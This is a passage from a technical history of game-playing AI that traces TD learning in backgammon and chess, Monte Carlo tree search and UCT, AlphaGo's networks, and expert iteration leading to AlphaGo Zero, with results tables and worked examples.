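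After 200,000 training games, which took two weeks on a workstation, the network won 66.2 per cent of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, up from about 1 per cent before training. Tesauro also trained identical networks on more than 15,000 positions in which he had marked the best move himself, and the best of these won only 59.4 per cent. Over 10,000 games, the self-taught network matched his earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from expert games using hand-designed features and had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Tesauro noted that this contradicted a widespread belief that a game program needed hand-crafted features to play well.

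Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the self-taught network and called the result TD-Gammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports the program's results against leading players, including the former world champions Bill Robertie and Paul Magriel.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Points won or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1991 | Robertie, Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 |
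| 2.0, 1992 | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 |
| 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | −1 |

A few dozen games are too few to rule out luck with the dice, but Robertie's analysis supported the results. He thought TD-Gammon 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game to the best humans, and that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of them. Starting with version 2.0, the program searched two plies ahead during play, averaging over the opponent's possible rolls, and later versions searched three plies ahead. This search improved its moves but supplied no training targets. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, thought its judgement was far better than his own in complicated positions, and that humans had an advantage only in technical ones, where a player can calculate.

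The program's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point, while the best move may be only a hundredth of a point better than the next. Tesauro explains why it still chose well with an example of two moves whose true chances of winning are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates 0.842 and 0.843 picks the wrong move despite being very accurate, while one that estimates 0.719 and 0.621 picks the right move despite large errors. The positions compared in a one-ply search differ by a single move, so the network's errors on them tend to be similar and largely cancel. A deep search compares positions that have less in common, so the program can rely less on its errors canceling.

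### Rollouts

Backgammon experts had begun to settle arguments with rollouts. They had a computer play on from each candidate position thousands of times, with new dice rolls each time, and compared the average results. For thirty years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by advancing one checker to a useful but exposed point. In a TD-Gammon rollout published in 1992, this move scored worse than a safer one with one of the rearmost checkers, and by 1995 the old move had almost disappeared from tournaments.

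A program can carry out the improvement step of policy iteration before each of its moves, for the current position only. Galperin (1994) presented the idea at a workshop, and Tesauro and Galperin tested it on a supercomputer in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1996). For each legal move, their program estimates the expected result of playing it and then letting a fixed policy choose all later moves for both sides. It then plays the move with the best estimate.

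The computation needed for a rollout grows only in proportion to the length of the game, unlike that of a full search, but it was still large. Telling apart moves that differ by a hundredth of a point takes about 10,000 games for each move. Even after the program dropped hopeless candidates early, one decision required about a million moves by the underlying policy. TD-Gammon's network was too slow for this, so the program stopped each simulated game after a few moves and used the network's estimate of the position reached. These truncated rollouts were at least ten times faster, partly because an estimate varies less from trial to trial than a final result.

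Tesauro and Galperin used about 800 test positions to measure how many points each player lost per move, on average, compared with the best available move.

| Policy | Loss without rollouts | Loss with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Linear function of the raw board | 0.040 | 0.0124 |
| Linear function with a few added features | 0.0291 | 0.0075 |
| Network with 10 hidden units (truncated) | 0.0152 | 0.0032 |
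| TD-Gammon 2.1, 80 hidden units (truncated) | 0.0120 | 0.0018 |

With rollouts, the simple linear player made decisions about as good as TD-Gammon's without look-ahead, so heavy computation during play could replace a great deal of training, but not all of it. The random player with rollouts was still much worse than any of the trained players without them. An ordinary two-ply search reduced TD-Gammon's loss only to 0.0084. Tesauro and Galperin estimated the loss of the world's best humans at 0.005 to 0.006 and thought that play with the truncated rollouts might be superhuman. However, the bottom row overstates the program's strength, because TD-Gammon's own rollouts had graded the test positions.

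Search removed a larger share of the errors made by stronger policies, from 60 per cent for the random player to 85 per cent for TD-Gammon. The gain in points shrank from 0.2 to 0.01 per move, the same trend as in the Hex experiments of 2019.

This search improved only the current move. Tesauro and Galperin proposed also using it to train the network, by moving the network's estimate for a position toward the value of the best move found by rollout. TD learning uses the move the network itself would choose. The rollout's move should be better, so its value should be a closer estimate of the position's value under correct play. They described this as work in progress and gave no results.

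### Chess without dice

Researchers soon tried TD learning in chess, Go and Othello. The results were disappointing compared with backgammon, and Tesauro thought the dice explained much of the difference. Dice lead a self-playing program into new positions even if it doesn't explore on its own. In a game without chance, two copies of the same program may keep repeating a narrow set of games and settle on a bad strategy that works only against itself. Dice also help even random games finish, so an untrained network gets real results to learn from. And they smooth the value function, because moving one checker usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, whereas moving a chess piece by one square can turn a win into a loss.

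Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000), in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, add that shallow search is good enough against human backgammon players, who probably can't look far ahead either. But a chess program needs deep search to avoid tactical mistakes, so it must be able to compute its value function very quickly. In the 1990s, this requirement ruled out neural networks for most purposes.

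NeuroChess had most of these problems. Its network, described in Thrun's *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* (1995), scored positions from 175 hand-designed features. The training target for each position was 0.98 times the network's value for the position two plies later, and the final position's target was 1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss.

Thrun expected this to need too many games. A network would need many examples of a knight attacking king and queen at once to learn that the danger depends on the queen's position and not on the number of weak pawns. He therefore trained a second network on 120,000 expert games to predict the features of a position two plies later. The program used this network to calculate how a small change in each feature now would affect the later position, and so how it should affect the current position's value. It trained the first network to match these slopes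 as well as the target values.

When both programs searched two plies, NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games (13 per cent) against GNU-Chess, a free program with a hand-designed linear evaluation. A version of NeuroChess without the slopes won 10 per cent. When GNU-Chess searched four plies, NeuroChess won 11 of 2,400 games.

The failures resembled Samuel's. A network that gave every position the value 0 met every target except the one at the end of each game, and those final targets were too rare to change its output, so Thrun had to make the final correction 20 times as strong. The program also moved its queen to the centre of the board within the first few moves. To save time, Thrun had taken many of the training positions from grandmaster games. Grandmasters put their queen in the centre only when it is safe, so the network learned to associate a central queen with winning. More self-play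 fixed this but made training far slower. In a 2002 post reprinted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Temporal Difference Learning* page, the programmer Bas Hamstra described a similar mistake. The side with an extra piece usually has more moves available, so training attributed his program's wins to mobility and kept raising its weight to ridiculous values.

NeuroChess also spent most of its time computing its network, which took about a hundred times as long as computing a good linear function. This left less time for search, so the network's evaluations had to be good enough to compensate.

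### Champions built by hand

The best programs of the decade gave little reason to think that learning was necessary. Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta built the checkers program Chinook from a deep search, a library of grandmasters' openings, a hand-tuned linear evaluation, and a database with the exact result of every position with eight or fewer pieces. In 1992 it lost a world title match to Marion Tinsley, the strongest player of the time, by four wins to two with 33 draws. It took the title in 1994, when Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six drawn games. Deep Blue, which had a similar design, beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. Thrun described most chess programs of the time as built this way.

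These programs suggested that learning in such games would have to work together with deep search. Samuel had combined the two in the 1950s, but according to the Chessprogramming wiki, programmers seem to have forgotten his solution until 1997. That year, Don Beal and Martin Smith published a way of training on the results of minimax searches, and Baxter's group independently published another.

### Three targets from one tree

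In the earlier example tree, the leaves score 3 and 5 after move A, and 2 and 9 after move B. Minimax makes A worth 3, B worth 2 and the root worth 3. The value function, applied directly, gives 1 for the root, 4 for the position after A and 6 for the position after B. The player chooses A, the opponent replies, and the player's next search returns 4.

| Method | Estimate that changes | Present value | Target |
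|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program | Root | 1 | 4, from the next search |
| TDLeaf | Leaf at the end of the best line | 3 | 4, from the next search |
| RootStrap | Root | 1 | 3, from the same search |
| TreeStrap | Root, A and B | 1, 4 and 6 | 3, 3 and 2, from the same search |

Baxter and colleagues reasoned that a program that always searches needs a good search result, and it doesn't matter how well the function scores the root directly. The search result of 3 is simply the score of one leaf, the one that both sides' best moves lead to. TDLeaf therefore applies TD(λ) to the sequence of these leaves, one from each search in the game, and uses the actual result as the last target. (A small change in the weights may make a different leaf the end of the best line. TDLeaf ignores this.)

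In *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search*, Veness, Silver and colleagues (2009) objected to training a position's estimate on the result of a later search. As Samuel had found, an opponent's blunder inflates that result, so it is a reliable target only when both players are already good. Their RootStrap method avoids the problem by training the estimate on a search from the position itself, before either player moves.

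TreeStrap does the same for every position inside the tree. In the example, this matters most for the position after B. The value function gives it 6, which is far too high, but the program won't play B, so a method that trains only on positions from the game never corrects the mistake. A similar position may be a leaf in a later search, and minimax will then favour moves that lead to it because of its inflated score. Large search trees consist mostly of positions that no sensible player would reach, and the function has to score those correctly too.

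With alpha-beta pruning, the search establishes only that B is worth at most 2. TreeStrap therefore lowers an estimate of 6 towards 2, but would leave an estimate of 1 unchanged because it already satisfies the bound.

### KnightCap

KnightCap, the chess program in which Baxter and colleagues tested TDLeaf, scored positions with a weighted sum of features. They gave the pieces their standard values, set all other weights to zero, and let the program play people and other programs on the Free Internet Chess Server. Over three days and 308 games, its rating rose from 1650, that of a reasonable club player, to 2150, about the level of a human master. Two repeats of the experiment ended at a similar level.

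As Samuel had done, Baxter and colleagues kept opponents' mistakes from distorting what the program learned. KnightCap ignored a rise in its score unless it had predicted the opponent's move. They also tried training it on the positions that occurred in the game instead of the leaves of the search, while still using search to choose moves, and its rating rose by only 200 points in 300 games.

KnightCap's fast progress depended heavily on its starting weights and its opponents. With every weight set to the value of a pawn, it began at a rating of about 1250 and had gained only 300 points after more than 1,000 games. A version that started from the standard piece values but learned from 600 games of self-play scored just 11 per cent against the internet-trained version. Baxter and colleagues attribute this to the repetitiveness of self-play in a game without dice. People on the server also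 preferred opponents of about their own strength, so KnightCap met better players as it improved, and they forced it into positions that it evaluated badly.

Beal and Smith's program learned sensible values for the pieces, but nothing else, in about 2,000 games of self-play in which it chose some moves at random. One failed run of 600 games therefore doesn't rule out self-play in chess.

With a learned opening book, KnightCap later reached a peak rating of 2575 on a different server, the Internet Chess Club. This overstates its progress, because an earlier paper, *KnightCap*, estimates that ratings there were 200 to 250 points higher than on the previous server. KnightCap's learned weights were 50 to 100 rating points better than a hand-coded set. The program beat Crafty, the best free chess program, when Crafty was limited to the same search depth, but faster programs that searched deeper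 routinely crushed KnightCap. Baxter and colleagues doubted that better weights would help much, because the value function would have to account for tactics without search.

They also tried TDLeaf in backgammon, starting from a network already trained by TD learning with one-ply search. Training it for another 50,000 games with two-ply search brought no measurable improvement. In backgammon, the best weights without look-ahead seem to have been nearly the best with it. Checkers was more like chess. Schaeffer and two colleagues applied TDLeaf to Chinook in 2001 and, according to Veness and colleagues, obtained an evaluation that compared well with the hand-tuned one. Schaeffer's team had also fixed the values of the ordinary piece and the king in advance.

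### Meep

Veness and colleagues wanted to do without such help. They took a tournament chess program called Bodo, replaced its evaluation with a weighted sum of 1,812 features, set the weights to small random numbers and named the result Meep. It learned by self-play in games of about five minutes, with a small opening book for variety. They trained versions with each method and had them play a tournament of about 16,000 games.

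| Training method | Best rating in the tournament |
|---|---|
| TreeStrap with alpha-beta | 2157 |
| TreeStrap with plain minimax | 1807 |
| RootStrap with alpha-beta | 1362 |
| TDLeaf | 1068 |
| None (random weights) | 250 |

The ratings are relative to the untrained player, which Veness and colleagues set at 250, and don't measure strength against humans. The alpha-beta versions of RootStrap and TreeStrap differ mainly in how much of each search they use for training. TreeStrap, which uses more, rated almost 800 points higher, giving it an expected score of about 99 per cent against RootStrap. Alpha-beta also did better than plain minimax because pruning let it search deeper in the same time, even though it gives only bounds for most positions. TDLeaf reached only weak amateur level from random weights, much as Baxter and colleagues had found with KnightCap.

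TreeStrap took its targets from its searches, never from the result of the game being played. The search applied the rules of chess and scored a checkmate as 9,999 points for the winner. When a search found a forced mate, the positions leading to it received targets that did not depend on the weights.

On the Internet Chess Club, where it played mostly humans, the self-taught Meep had a rating that ranged from 1950 to 2197, the level of a weak master. No chess program had done as well with weights learned entirely from self-play. A version trained against Shredder, a commercial program of grandmaster strength, was about 150 points better, so a strong opponent still helped, but much less than it had helped KnightCap. Meep took its hand-designed features, such as pawn structure and king safety, from Bodo, and training set only their weights.

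## Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaGo, 2006 to 2016

By the late 1990s, programs that combined deep search with a hand-tuned evaluation function played checkers and chess at world-champion strength. The same design failed in Go. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, replaced it and needed no evaluation function. By 2016, DeepMind had combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks in AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players.

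Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move, but a player can capture a group of them by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives typical figures of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess.

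Go programs were held back by the lack of a good evaluation function as well as by the size of the tree. In 2006 the programmer Rémi Coulom noted in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that Go on a 9 by 9 board has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves in each. Chess methods still could not produce a program that outplayed experienced humans on it. All stones are alike, so counting them is a poor guide to who is ahead, and whether a group survives may depend on a fight many moves away. Shannon and Samuel had avoided evaluating unsettled positions by stopping the search only in quiet ones, but most Go positions are unsettled even when nobody can capture anything.

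### Random games in place of an evaluation

A program can also judge a Go position with rollouts, as in backgammon, using random moves instead of dice to vary the games. It scores each finished game by the rules, so it needs no knowledge of what a good position looks like.

Random simulated games can overrate a move because the simulated opponent may miss strong replies. Suppose a move allows the opponent ten replies, one of which wins for the opponent while the other nine lose. If the simulated opponent picks a reply at random, the move appears to win 90 per cent of the time, although a competent opponent would always beat it. Playing more random games makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

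Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) corrects this by storing the early moves of its simulated games in a tree and improving its choices among them as results accumulate. Each simulation has four phases.

1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the program follows moves through the tree, favouring those with good results so far and those it has seldom tried.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
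3. **Simulation.** It plays the rest of the game with a fast, largely random policy.
4. **Back-up.** It adds the result to the record of every move it followed through the tree.

If a move has won 5 of its 9 simulations and wins the next, its average rises from 0.56 to 0.60. In the example with ten replies, the simulated opponent soon finds that one reply does better than the others and chooses it more and more often. The original move's average then falls from 0.9 towards 0. The program can stop whenever its time runs out, and it usually plays the move with the most simulations.

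Earlier programs permanently discarded moves that did badly in the first simulations. Coulom objected that a move may look bad until the search finds the follow-up that makes it work. His program, Crazy Stone, gave each move simulations roughly in proportion to its estimated chance of being better than the current best move, and never let that estimate reach zero.

Coulom also tested ways to back values up the tree. The average is too low for the player to move, because it includes simulations of bad moves. The maximum, which minimax uses, is too high when the estimates are noisy. He measured each method's error against the value the search gave after twice as many simulations. After 128 simulations, the typical error was 6.4 points of score for the average and 41.7 for the maximum. After 262,144 simulations, the errors were 1.9 and 1.5. Crazy Stone shifted gradually from the average towards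 the maximum. AlphaGo later used averages, which approach the maximum as the best move takes up a growing share of the simulations.

### The UCT rule

In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, took their selection rule from a problem about slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown average payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that may turn out to be better. Their method, UCT, treats every position in the tree as such a row of machines, with one machine for each move. In position s it selects the move a with the highest value of

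Q(s,a) + c√(ln N(s) / N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that went through the move, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s,a) is the number of times the search tried the move there, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly while the search tries others. On the opponent's turns, the program reverses the sign of the results so that the search favors moves that are good for the opponent.

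In a position with 100 visits, move A might have won 60 per cent of 80 simulations and move B 50 per cent of 20. With c = 1, A's win rate plus exploration bonus is 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B's is 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the search tries B next. B's bonus shrinks with each try, so if B keeps winning half the time, the search returns to A after about 20 more tries.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for problems of limited length, the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root tends to zero as the number of simulations grows. But their bound falls too slowly to give much assurance about any real search. It falls as a power of the number of simulations, with an exponent proportional to (Δ/36)², where Δ is the gap in value between the best move and the next best. For a gap of 0.1, (Δ/36)² is about 0.000008.

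Their experiments were more encouraging. On artificial game trees with two moves per position and a depth of 20, UCT found the right move after about as many simulations as alpha-beta needed to evaluate leaf positions, roughly the square root of the number of leaves in the tree. When the simulations chose every move at random, the error rate leveled off but remained substantial.

The slot-machine analogy is imperfect because a gambler loses money on every bad play, while a search can try bad moves without harm as long as its final choice is good. Coulom had raised this point against earlier methods of this kind. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman later argued that UCT is unlikely to be the best Monte Carlo tree search for a program that only has to choose its next action.

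### From small boards to strong amateurs

Coulom reports that Crazy Stone won the 9 by 9 tournament at the 11th Computer Olympiad, but it was not yet the best program at that size. Against GNU Go, a free program of the older kind, it won 25 per cent of its games with four minutes per game and 36 per cent with sixteen. Crazy Stone judged the whole board better but lost to long tactical sequences. Coulom doubted that searching the whole board with a single tree was reasonable at 19 by 19.

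*MoGo*, a presentation by Gelly, Wang and colleagues (2006), describes a program that used UCT with more realistic simulated moves. The program entered its first tournaments in July 2006 and by early August was top-rated on a 9 by 9 Go server. Plaat, who had worked on minimax programs, recalls how much this upset researchers' assumptions. They had learned to check every move, since a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack, but a search that deliberately skipped moves played better.

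Programmers then added hand-made patterns, along with policies trained to predict human moves, and their programs reached strong amateur level on the full board. But Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, still judged them far weaker than the best humans.

MCTS improves its evaluations during a search, since the results of early simulations guide later ones. But like any other search, it needs a trained function to carry its results over to new positions.

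### Training a fast network on slow searches

In 2014, Guo, Singh and colleagues trained such a function for seven Atari games in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. The best real-time player at the time was DQN, a DeepMind program whose neural network chose actions from the last few screen images without search. UCT scored much higher in most games but had two unfair advantages. It could copy the game's hidden state and try actions in the emulator, and it took seconds to choose each action in games that run at 60 frames per second.

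For most games, Guo and colleagues let UCT simulate 10,000 sequences of up to 300 actions before every choice. They recorded 800 complete games for each title, which took a few days of computing. Then they trained a network with the same design as DQN's to reproduce the search results from the last four screen images. The network took a ten-thousandth of a second per choice and did not need access to the emulator's memory.

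They compared three kinds of training. "Values" trained the network to predict the value that UCT gave each action, and "Actions" trained it only to predict the action UCT preferred. Both used positions from games that UCT had played, but when the network plays for itself, its mistakes lead to situations UCT would never have reached. The "interleaved" version therefore started with 200 UCT games and trained the network on them. The network then played the next 200 games while UCT labelled each situation with the action it would have chosen, and the network was retrained. This was repeated until there were 800 games.

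| Game | DQN | Values | Actions | Actions, interleaved | UCT search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 2,405 | 5,342 | 5,388 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 168 | 143 | 175 | 215 | 406 |
| Enduro | 470 | 566 | 558 | 601 | 788 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 12,755 | 11,574 | 13,189 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 1,024 | 2,273 | 2,701 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 441 | 672 | 670 | 2,354 |

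The networks trained on actions beat DQN in every game except Pong, where all the players scored close to the maximum of 21. Networks trained to predict values did about as well as those trained on actions in some games and much worse in others. This may be because a network that must get the size of every value right has less capacity left for ranking the actions, though Guo and colleagues did not test this. Training on situations from the network's own play helped in four games and made little difference in the other three.

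None of the networks matched the search, and they also copied its weaknesses. In Seaquest, the player's submarine earns a large reward for bringing six divers to the surface. Collecting them takes longer than the 300 actions UCT looked ahead, so neither UCT nor the network tried to rescue them. A full loop could have used a trained value function to evaluate the positions where the search stopped, extending its reach a little each round. Here the search never changed. Even in the interleaved version, the network affected only which situations UCT labelled.

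Two years later, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, used learning to improve search instead. They trained a function that adds extra rewards during UCT's search, to help when rewards are rare or the search cannot look far enough ahead.

### AlphaGo's networks

AlphaGo used learned functions throughout its search. DeepMind trained them in stages, starting with a policy network that took the board as a 19 by 19 image. The network trained on about 29 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on an internet server. On positions held back from training, its first choice matched the human's move 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier result by another group.

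The most accurate version of AlphaGo's policy network was a poor choice for guiding the search. It averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds. The version DeepMind used in matches took 5 milliseconds and was right 55.4 per cent of the time. The more accurate version won 69 per cent of games against the match version when neither used search, but only 5 per cent when both guided a search with the same thinking time.

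Taking 5 milliseconds per move was far too slow for simulated games, so DeepMind also trained a simple rollout policy on local patterns of stones. It predicted only 24.2 per cent of human moves but chose each move in 2 microseconds.

Next, Silver and colleagues made a copy of the policy network and trained it to win instead of to imitate. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with no search on either side, and after each game they adjusted its weights for every move it had played:

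Δw = αz∇log p(a|s)

p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to the move it played, α is the step size, and z is 1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost. The update makes every move the network played more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. This method, a policy gradient, also rewards bad moves in games the network won, but over many games good moves occur more often in wins and the errors tend to cancel. After about 1.3 million games, or one day on 50 graphics processors, the new network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original. It also won 85 per cent against Pachi, a strong open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

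The last stage produced a value network. Silver and colleagues first trained it to predict the winners of complete human games, but it memorized the results. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share one result, so the network could match a position to its game and output that game's result. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones.

They then generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. The imitating network played the opening moves up to a random point, the program made one completely random legal move, and the improved network played both sides to the end. The position after the random move became the training example, and the game's final result was its target. The errors were now 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions. These targets contain none of the value network's own estimates, so they provide the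 anchor that Samuel's method lacked. However, they measure who wins when the improved policy network plays both sides without looking ahead, which is narrower than correct play.

### Combining the networks with rollouts

AlphaGo's search followed the four phases of MCTS, with the networks doing part of the work. In selection it chose the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + cP(s,a)√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

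a variant of a rule known as PUCT. P(s,a) is the policy network's probability for the move. UCT gives all untried moves the same unlimited bonus, so in a Go position it has to try some 250 moves before repeating any. Here a move with a probability of 0.4 starts with 40 times the bonus of one with 0.01, and the search may never get round to the second.

DeepMind used the network that imitated humans to supply P, although the network trained to win was the better player. The imitating network gave better search results, presumably because people choose a variety of promising moves while the other network concentrated on a single one. The value network, however, worked better when it was trained on the stronger player's games.

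When a simulation reached the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluated the position both with the value network and by playing one game to the end with the rollout policy, and gave the two results equal weight. To see how much each part contributed, Silver and colleagues played versions of the program against each other at five seconds per move.

| Policy network | Evaluation of positions | Elo rating |
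|---|---|---|
| Yes | Value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Yes | Rollouts only | 2,416 |
| Yes | Value network only | 2,177 |
| No | Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| No | Value network only | 1,655 |
| No | Rollouts only | 1,457 |
| Yes | None (no search) | 1,517 |

The versions without the policy network took their move probabilities from simple patterns. Crazy Stone, the best older program, was rated 1,929, so AlphaGo could beat it without rollouts. Rollouts were still useful, however. With the policy network in place, they did better alone than the value network did, and using both added 474 points over rollouts alone. The combination probably helped because the two methods made different errors. The value network approximated the results of games between strong players, while a rollout gave the exact result of a game between weak ones. Search added 1,373 points to the policy network,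 far more than it later added to networks in Hex, but the comparison is loose because AlphaGo's search also brought in the value network and the rollouts.

### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015, a version spread over 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors played Fan Hui, the European champion, and won all five formal games and three of five faster informal games. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before.

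In March 2016 a newer version of AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul and won four games to one. According to Plaat, experts had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. AlphaGo had examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because its policy network selected the moves worth examining.

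### Where the training targets came from

In the system that Silver and colleagues published in 2016, search used the networks but produced none of their training targets. The first policy network learned from human moves. Its successor and the value network learned from the results of games in which both sides played without search. In a second round of policy training, also without search, DeepMind subtracted the value network's estimate from each result, so that winning an already won position counted for little. This gave a small improvement. AlphaGo's searches chose far better moves than its policy network, but training did not use those moves.

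The version that played Lee Sedol had partly closed the loop between search and learning. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues published its details only in 2017, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which introduced its successor, AlphaGo Zero. They had trained the earlier version's value network on the results of fast games that the full AlphaGo program, including search, played against itself, and had repeated this several times. A better value network improved the search, the search played better games, and the results of those games trained the next value network. They call this an initial step towards the method of AlphaGo Zero. The training targets were still only wins and losses. Silver and colleagues do not report training the policy network on the moves that search preferred. That network had learned from human games, according to Okun's account of a talk by David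 Silver in May 2017.

In a later tournament, the Lee Sedol version rated 3,739 and the Fan Hui version 3,144. The 595-point difference did not come from the new targets alone, since the Lee Sedol version also had larger networks, longer training and faster chips that let it evaluate more positions per second.

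## Search as the teacher: Expert Iteration, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, 2017 and 2018

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had trained its value network on games it played with search, but its policy network still learned from people. In 2017 two groups independently trained the policy on the moves that search preferred. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) did this for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and named the method expert iteration. DeepMind did it for Go in AlphaGo Zero, and then for chess and shogi in AlphaZero. None of these programs learned from human games.

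### Expert and apprentice

In ordinary imitation learning, an apprentice learns to copy a fixed expert, so it is unlikely to become much better than that expert. Expert iteration builds a new expert after every round by using the apprentice to guide a search.

1. The apprentice, a neural network, plays games against itself without search, and the program picks positions from them.
2. The expert, a Monte Carlo tree search guided by the apprentice, searches from each position.
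3. The program trains a network to reproduce the results of these searches. This is the new apprentice.
4. The new apprentice guides the next expert.

Guo's Atari networks of 2014 went through the first three steps, but their search stayed the same throughout. The fourth step closes the loop.

How fast the apprentice improves depends on how much stronger the expert is and how much of that advantage the next apprentice learns. If search adds 200 Elo points and training captures half of them, the apprentice gains 100 points in that round. A longer search increases the possible gain per round, but the program can then label fewer positions in the same time.

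### What to copy from the search

Guo's best networks were trained to predict only the action the search chose. Anthony and colleagues compared this target with one based on how often the search tried each move. If the search tried a move in 3,000 of its 10,000 simulations, the second target gave that move a probability of 0.3.

Suppose the two main moves in one position received 5,100 and 4,900 simulations, and those in another received 9,900 and 100. A network that gives the less-visited move a probability of 0.9 has made a serious mistake only in the second position. If the target is just the chosen move, the loss is −log 0.1 = 2.30 in both positions. If the target is the visit counts, the loss is 1.23 in the first and 2.28 in the second. When a network can't get every position right, training on visit counts therefore favors accuracy in the positions where the choice matters. Visit counts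 also show how good the rejected moves looked, which is useful because the next search will use the network's probabilities for every move.

Anthony and colleagues trained two networks on the same 100,000 positions searched by plain MCTS, one on the moves the search chose and the other on its visit counts. Both mispredicted the search's preferred move about 47 per cent of the time. But the network trained on visit counts was stronger by 50 Elo points, give or take 13, so its mistakes must have been less serious.

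They then added 300,000 positions from the network's own games, which brought another 120 points. Without any search, the resulting network won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search that had taught it, whereas Guo's networks had remained much weaker than their teacher.

### Results in Hex

Putting this network back into the search produced a much stronger expert, which won 97 per cent of its games against plain MCTS with the same number of simulations. Evaluating the network halved the search speed, but doubling plain MCTS's simulations would have raised its win rate only to 56 per cent.

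Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with the policy gradient method DeepMind had used for AlphaGo. Both started from the same imitating network and used the same architecture. Over five training runs each, expert iteration learned faster and reached a higher level for the same number of network evaluations. It also improved steadily and varied little between runs. Anthony and colleagues attribute this stability to the search, which considers several replies to every move it recommends. A policy gradient learns from what worked against the current opponent, who may have missed the best reply.

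Frequent updates helped as well. One version collected 243,000 moves before each round of training and discarded them afterwards. Versions that trained after collecting much smaller batches and kept older data did substantially better, because the expert could use each improvement sooner.

These experiments used only a policy network. Training a value network would have required results from more than 100,000 independent games, which the expert was too slow to play. To add one, Anthony and colleagues used the results of games the apprentice played without search, much as DeepMind had done in 2016. The value estimates made the expert considerably better, and the next apprentices soon improved too. Apprentices from late in training, playing without search, comfortably beat earlier experts, which combined an older network with search.

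The final program won 75.3 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both used 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3 per cent when MoHex used 100,000. MoHex used a hand-made theorem prover to discard bad moves, and versions of it had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. The result is less impressive because all the games were on a small 9 by 9 board and a newer version of MoHex was roughly 250 points stronger.

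In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony and colleagues measured how much the quality of the teacher matters. They ran the loop with three kinds of search: MCTS, simulations whose policy adapts during the search, and simulations with a fixed policy. When all three used the same trained network to choose moves, MCTS was on average about 85 Elo points better than the fixed simulations, and the adaptive ones were in between. The networks trained with each search ranked in the same order, and the differences between them grew during training because each round starts from what the previous teacher achieved.

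### AlphaGo Zero's network and search

AlphaGo Zero replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks with one network that has two outputs. Silver and colleagues gave it the positions of both players' stones over the last eight turns and the colour to play. It needs some past positions because the rules forbid repeating a position. The network returns a probability p for each point on the board and for passing, and a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move.

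Silver and colleagues tested the new design by training four networks on the same collection of self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo's older architecture with a residual network, in which groups of layers add corrections to their input instead of replacing it, raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points. Combining policy and value in one network added about another 600. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves, but it predicted winners better and needed less computation. They think the main benefit came from making the network use a single description of the board for both tasks.

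AlphaGo Zero's search no longer played simulated games to the end. When a simulation reached a new position, the network evaluated it once. The network's move probabilities guided later simulations through that position, and the search passed the value back up the tree. In 2016, removing these rollouts from AlphaGo had lowered its rating by 713 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero could presumably do without them because its value estimates were much better.

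### One choice inside the search

AlphaGo Zero selects moves inside the tree by the same PUCT rule as its predecessor, taking the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + cP(s,a)√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

As before, Q is the move's average value, P is the network's probability for it, and N is the number of visits. The second term is the exploration bonus. Suppose c is 1.5 and a position with three legal moves has been visited 15 times.

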